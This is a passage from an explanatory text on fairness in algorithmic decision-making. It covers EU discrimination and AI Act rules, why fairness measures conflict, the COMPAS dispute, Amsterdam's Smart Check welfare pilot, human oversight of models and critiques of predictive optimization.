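European law has a close counterpart to disparate impact, called *indirect discrimination*. A neutral-looking rule that puts people of one race or sex, for example, at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An insurer or lender therefore has to justify a strong proxy feature even if it never meant to discriminate.

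Using the attribute directly is even riskier. Barry and Charpentier describe a 2011 ruling by the EU's highest court that banned insurers from setting prices by sex, although sex predicts claims. Insurers can still use mileage. The court reasoned partly that people have no influence over their sex.

These laws cover only a fixed list of attributes. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* warns that an AI system may sort people into new groups that match none of these attributes and still treat them unfairly, for example by making poor people poorer.

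European developers also have trouble getting the data they need to test for bias. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about race, health and some other sensitive topics unless an exception applies. Matthews notes that this may make it harder to follow Caruana's advice to train a model with the sensitive attribute and neutralize it afterward. Sex and age are not on the list, so the problem is greatest for race and disability.

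The EU's 2024 AI Act partly removes this obstacle for high-risk systems, which include most systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Article 10 requires their builders to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also lets them process sensitive data for that purpose, but only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must not pass the sensitive data on, and they must record why they needed it, restrict who can see it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

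European law thus explicitly recognizes that a builder may need to know people's race to treat them fairly. The permission covers finding and correcting bias, but does not allow a lender to charge people different prices because of their race.

Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. It also proposed that the permission to use sensitive data cover other AI systems. A builder should check which dates and conditions now apply before collecting data on race under this permission.

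## Testing before use, monitoring after, and deciding whether to stop

Someone has to decide whether a model is good enough to use. Tests alone can't settle this, because sensible measures of fairness conflict with one another, and a model that does well on old records can fail on new cases. Matthews lists failing to measure the social impact of a deployed system as a separate antipattern. Builders are tempted to skip this measurement because the final test feels like the end of the work.

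### Why no model passes every fairness test

In both groups, 40% of the people flagged by the imaginary lender's model defaulted, and the model flagged 80% of all defaulters. But the false positive rate was 13.3% in group A and 30% in group B. These rates had to differ because the groups had different default rates while the other two measures were equal.

Let *p* be the share of a group who are true cases (here, people who default), TPR the share of true cases the model finds, and PPV the share of its flags that are correct. Out of *N* people, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is 1.5 when 40% of flags are correct. Dividing the wrong flags by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who aren't true cases gives

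false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The false positive rate is the ratio of true cases to non-cases, times the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags, times the share of true cases found. In group A, 10% of people default, so the rate is 1/9 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 13.3%. In group B, 20% default, so the rate is 1/4 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 30%.

The lender can equalize the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. If it wants a 13.3% rate in group B while keeping 40% of flags correct, it can find only 36% of that group's defaulters instead of 80%. To keep finding 80%, it would need 60% of its flags in group B to be correct. Flagged applicants in group B would then have a 60% risk of default, compared with 40% in the other group, although the lender refuses everyone it flags.

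*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, and that the average score is *x* among people who aren't true cases and *y* among those who are, whichever group they belong to. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of true cases, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

Both equations can hold only if the groups have the same rate of true cases (*p*) or the model makes no errors (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1).

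A builder can't use this result to excuse every gap in false positive rates, because the gap it explains is small when the groups default at similar rates. If 11% of group B defaulted instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be 14.8%, barely above group A's.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined its use in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them with criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag:

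| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. Northpointe's measure suits a judge who wants to know what a high score means. ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies.

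Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the formula above to show that both sides' figures could be right. When flags are about equally reliable and the groups reoffend at different rates, some imbalance in the errors is unavoidable. If White defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants and the formula's other two terms had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a higher threshold than ProPublica's, which critics had said was too low.

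*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that inflated the share of all defendants who reoffended within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. The second and last rows of the table are therefore unreliable, but the mistake had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasized.

The argument over fairness drew attention away from how poorly COMPAS predicted reoffending. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it gave the reoffender the higher risk category about 64% of the time. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending just as accurately. A simple model with two features was also nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137.

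The tool didn't even meet Northpointe's own standard when men and women were compared. Of the people it rated high-risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended but only 47.5% of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use.

Mathematics can't determine which measure should count, so Chouldechova looks at what happens to the people flagged. Suppose a court held everyone with a flag for 30 extra days (an invented penalty). Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than White defendants, because the false positive rate for Black defendants is 21.4 percentage points higher. If a flag instead brought drug treatment or help finding work, the same gap would give Black defendants more help. No analysis of these data can settle whether arrests measure crime equally well in both groups, a question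 that affects every row of the table.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal came to light, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check, hoping to prevent fraud while protecting people's rights. The project is a useful test of good practice because the city followed most of the usual advice and let journalists examine the results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the project unfolded, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* provides the figures.

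When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city meant Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

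The model used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, age, nationality and postal code. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a relative of the readable additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application had been worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was partly subjective.

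The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch nationals in four ways:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
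| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure understated the gap among people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, but 70% more likely according to the false positive rate, which excludes applicants whose papers needed investigating.

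The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Afterward, the model wrongly flagged about the same share of both groups. It also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city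 informally, warned that balancing the model by nationality would not necessarily protect migrant women.

### What happened in the pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register lists April to July. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Its biases had also reversed since the first test, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants.

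Flags probably increased because more than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model finds 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If half of the applications are faulty, 80% of its flags are correct, but if 7% are faulty, it flags 24% of applicants and only 23% of those flags are correct. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

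The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. If, for example, the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the model treated men and women identically. The pilot was too small to prove that the model discriminated against women, but the city was responsible for showing that the model was fair, and it couldn't do that either.

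The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' earlier record.

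Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on its own staff and other costs, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered these costs in about three months. The register now lists the model as out of use, but the entry still includes the claims that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

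### Four readings of Smart Check

The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had objected long before the pilot. City staff first presented the plan to its 15 members in late 2021, about two years into the project. Their comments led the city to use fewer features and drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said the council also knew that the existing process discriminated. Members wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the burden of reporting every small change in circumstances.

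De Zwart similarly thinks the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on a project that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He would rather see an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the model could still work and wanted about 12 more months. His case has some merit, since the threshold was a simple mistake and the biases might have been partly noise. But the city had already reweighted the model once, and the result had not carried over to the pilot, so the city had little reason to trust another correction without another trial.

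The evidence justified stopping the model, but Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that this also meant going back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. That seems the most serious criticism of how the project ended. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

The episode was arguably a success, because the city tested its model on live cases, published unflattering results and stopped before scoring everyone. Those steps don't address council member Elisabeth IJmker's complaint that the money could have paid for more personal contact with the people the city was trying to reach.

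### From acceptance criteria to a switch-off

An organization should write down its criteria for success before it trains the model. Otherwise it can choose a measure that the finished model happens to pass, and the Smart Check table shows how much choice there is. The criteria should name the fairness measure, explain why it fits the harm, set the largest acceptable gap, and state how much better than the current process the model must be. People the model will judge should help choose the criteria, early enough to change the plan or reject it. The criteria should also set a minimum number of cases. If 7% of applications are faulty, a pilot of 1,600 will contain only about 112 faulty ones, too few to show how many the model misses in a small group.

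The builder then measures the existing process by the same criteria. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a model with a 10-point gap is better or worse than the process it would replace. Several people should judge a random sample of old cases without seeing their colleagues' decisions, because the recorded decisions can't be used to check their own accuracy.

Next, the model runs silently, scoring real cases as they arrive without showing the scores to anyone who makes decisions. This is safer than a pilot and would have revealed within weeks that Smart Check flagged too many cases. Staff investigate only the cases they choose, so to avoid selective labels again, the organization also has to investigate some cases that only the model flagged and a random sample of those that neither staff nor the model flagged.

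A silent run can't show what happens when people act on the scores. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) recommends judging such systems as interventions instead of focusing on isolated prediction tasks. In a pilot, the organization can choose at random which cases get a score, then compare outcomes for people with and without scores. A welfare agency would count missed payments, debts and needless home visits as well as errors found. The pilot needs an end date so that it doesn't become permanent while everyone waits for the results.

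After launch, the organization repeats the tests by group, because applicants, rules and staff habits change. Eight group comparisons a month add up to 96 tests a year, and at the usual 5% significance level, about five will be false alarms even if nothing is wrong. A sensible rule is to investigate any large gap but act automatically only if it persists in new data. The organization should also keep checking a random sample of people the model didn't flag, since errors about them rarely produce complaints.

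Internal measures can still miss the damage. Matthews describes how Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions. Errors in the system made it almost impossible for many people to submit the required paperwork, and the state treated any departure from the new process as a refusal to cooperate and canceled their benefits. A count of completed applications wouldn't have included these people. An organization therefore has to analyze the cases that reached a decision and also ask people who dropped out what happened.

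Appeals can uncover such failures if people can use them. Matthews argues that, besides correcting their records, people should be able to present other evidence, which a human can weigh alongside the score. The organization can record how many people in each group appeal and how many win. If one group's appeals succeed far more often, the model may be making more mistakes about that group, although better advice could also explain the difference.

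Finally, a named person must have the authority to switch the model off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) illustrates this with a hiring system that transcribes and evaluates interviews. Recruiters may ignore its evaluation of any applicant and make their own, and the people overseeing the system may stop it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight into questions for such systems, including when staff shouldn't use the system and whether it suspends itself when uncertainty passes a set limit. The budget of the person who can switch the model off shouldn't depend on it. The organization also has to keep enough trained staff to take over, or stopping the model will also stop the service.

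### Whether human reviewers correct models

Having a person make the final decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though many organizations promise it in response to concerns about a model. The doctors who could correct the health score, for example, barely did so. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) discusses an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

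People do better when they can see the mistake. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well untrained people could check matches made by commercial face recognition software. They caught about 80% of the false matches made at the software's strictest setting. But they were only moderately good at telling false matches from true ones, so they probably rejected many true matches too. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. As the software improves, reviewers will therefore see mostly difficult errors.

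Researchers have studied judges most closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examines bail decisions in a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode it for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same number of people. On average, pretrial misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges.

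The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges put more weight on facts the algorithm didn't use, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

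In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about algorithms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it. Its recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, so following them would have meant cash bail for more people who would not have committed a crime if released.

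The two results are compatible. The first study compares judges with an algorithm that releases the same number of people, so it tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. The second tests a tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on the threshold someone chose. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still make bad recommendations because its threshold is too strict.

Recommendations also affect how much blame judges expect. In a study of bail in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges felt less exposed if the decision turned out badly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports Albright's finding that judges overrode the recommended default in favor of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable White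 ones. Matthews warns that blame can also shift the other way, when an organization keeps a person in the process mainly to take the blame if the system fails.

The best result for human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed in foster care within two years. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

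The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so that finding is less certain.

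These social workers knew things the score didn't include, understood what went into it and discussed each case together. A reviewer who sees only the score and an "approve" button has none of those advantages. An organization that relies on reviewers should record each override and its reason, and check whether overrides improve decisions for each group.

### The case against predicting people's futures

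Wang and colleagues think many of these systems should not exist. They use the term *predictive optimization* for machine learning that predicts a person's future and uses the prediction to make a decision about them. COMPAS and the health score based on cost fit the definition. Software that predicts where crime will occur doesn't, and neither does a program that applies rules written by officials.

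They examine eight such systems and argue that all of them share seven flaws. Earlier sections covered four of these: poor proxy labels, training data unlike the people the model will judge, low accuracy and unequal errors. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Extra tutoring won't help a student who is likely to drop out because they are moving to another city. Setting high bail because of a predicted risk can itself make reoffending more likely.

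The remaining two flaws concern the people being judged. None of the eight systems gave them a satisfactory way to contest a decision, and Wang and colleagues argue that a proper appeals process would use up much of the promised savings. People also change their behavior to suit a score. A proposed system for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. This would have favored patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger, and so would have weakened the incentive for patients to protect their kidneys. That was one reason for rejecting the proposal.

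Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. This standard is stricter when a government makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the result is a burden such as jail instead of an opportunity. As alternatives, the researchers suggest that a college could draw lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and that a court could help defendants get to their hearings instead of predicting who will miss them.

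Their evidence is partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy. They also picked especially consequential systems, so the table can't show how common the flaws are elsewhere. The request that developers justify their systems is still reasonable, because developers have the data and the people affected usually don't.

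The main reply is that the people these systems replace may make worse decisions. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a justice system in which judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm's release decisions could reduce both every category of crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The finding that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm also supports this reply.

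This is a strong argument against leaving judges' decisions unexamined, but it doesn't answer every objection. These comparisons measure how well judges and algorithms predict misconduct. They don't test whether defendants can contest a score, or whether reminders and transport to court would do more good than either kind of prediction. A fair burden of proof would apply to whoever or whatever makes the decision, including the caseworkers Amsterdam went back to.

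Child protection is the hardest case for both sides. One of the eight systems is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families reported for possible child abuse or neglect, and Oregon dropped a similar tool after criticism of it. But when Grimon and Mills tested another similar tool, fewer children were hurt. One of that tool's developers helps lead the research program their study belongs to, but they registered their plan in advance and used hospital records that the child protection agency didn't control. Wang and colleagues ask for this kind of justification. The trial supports giving the score to experienced staff who are free to disregard it, and its estimates suggest that following the score automatically would have been worse.
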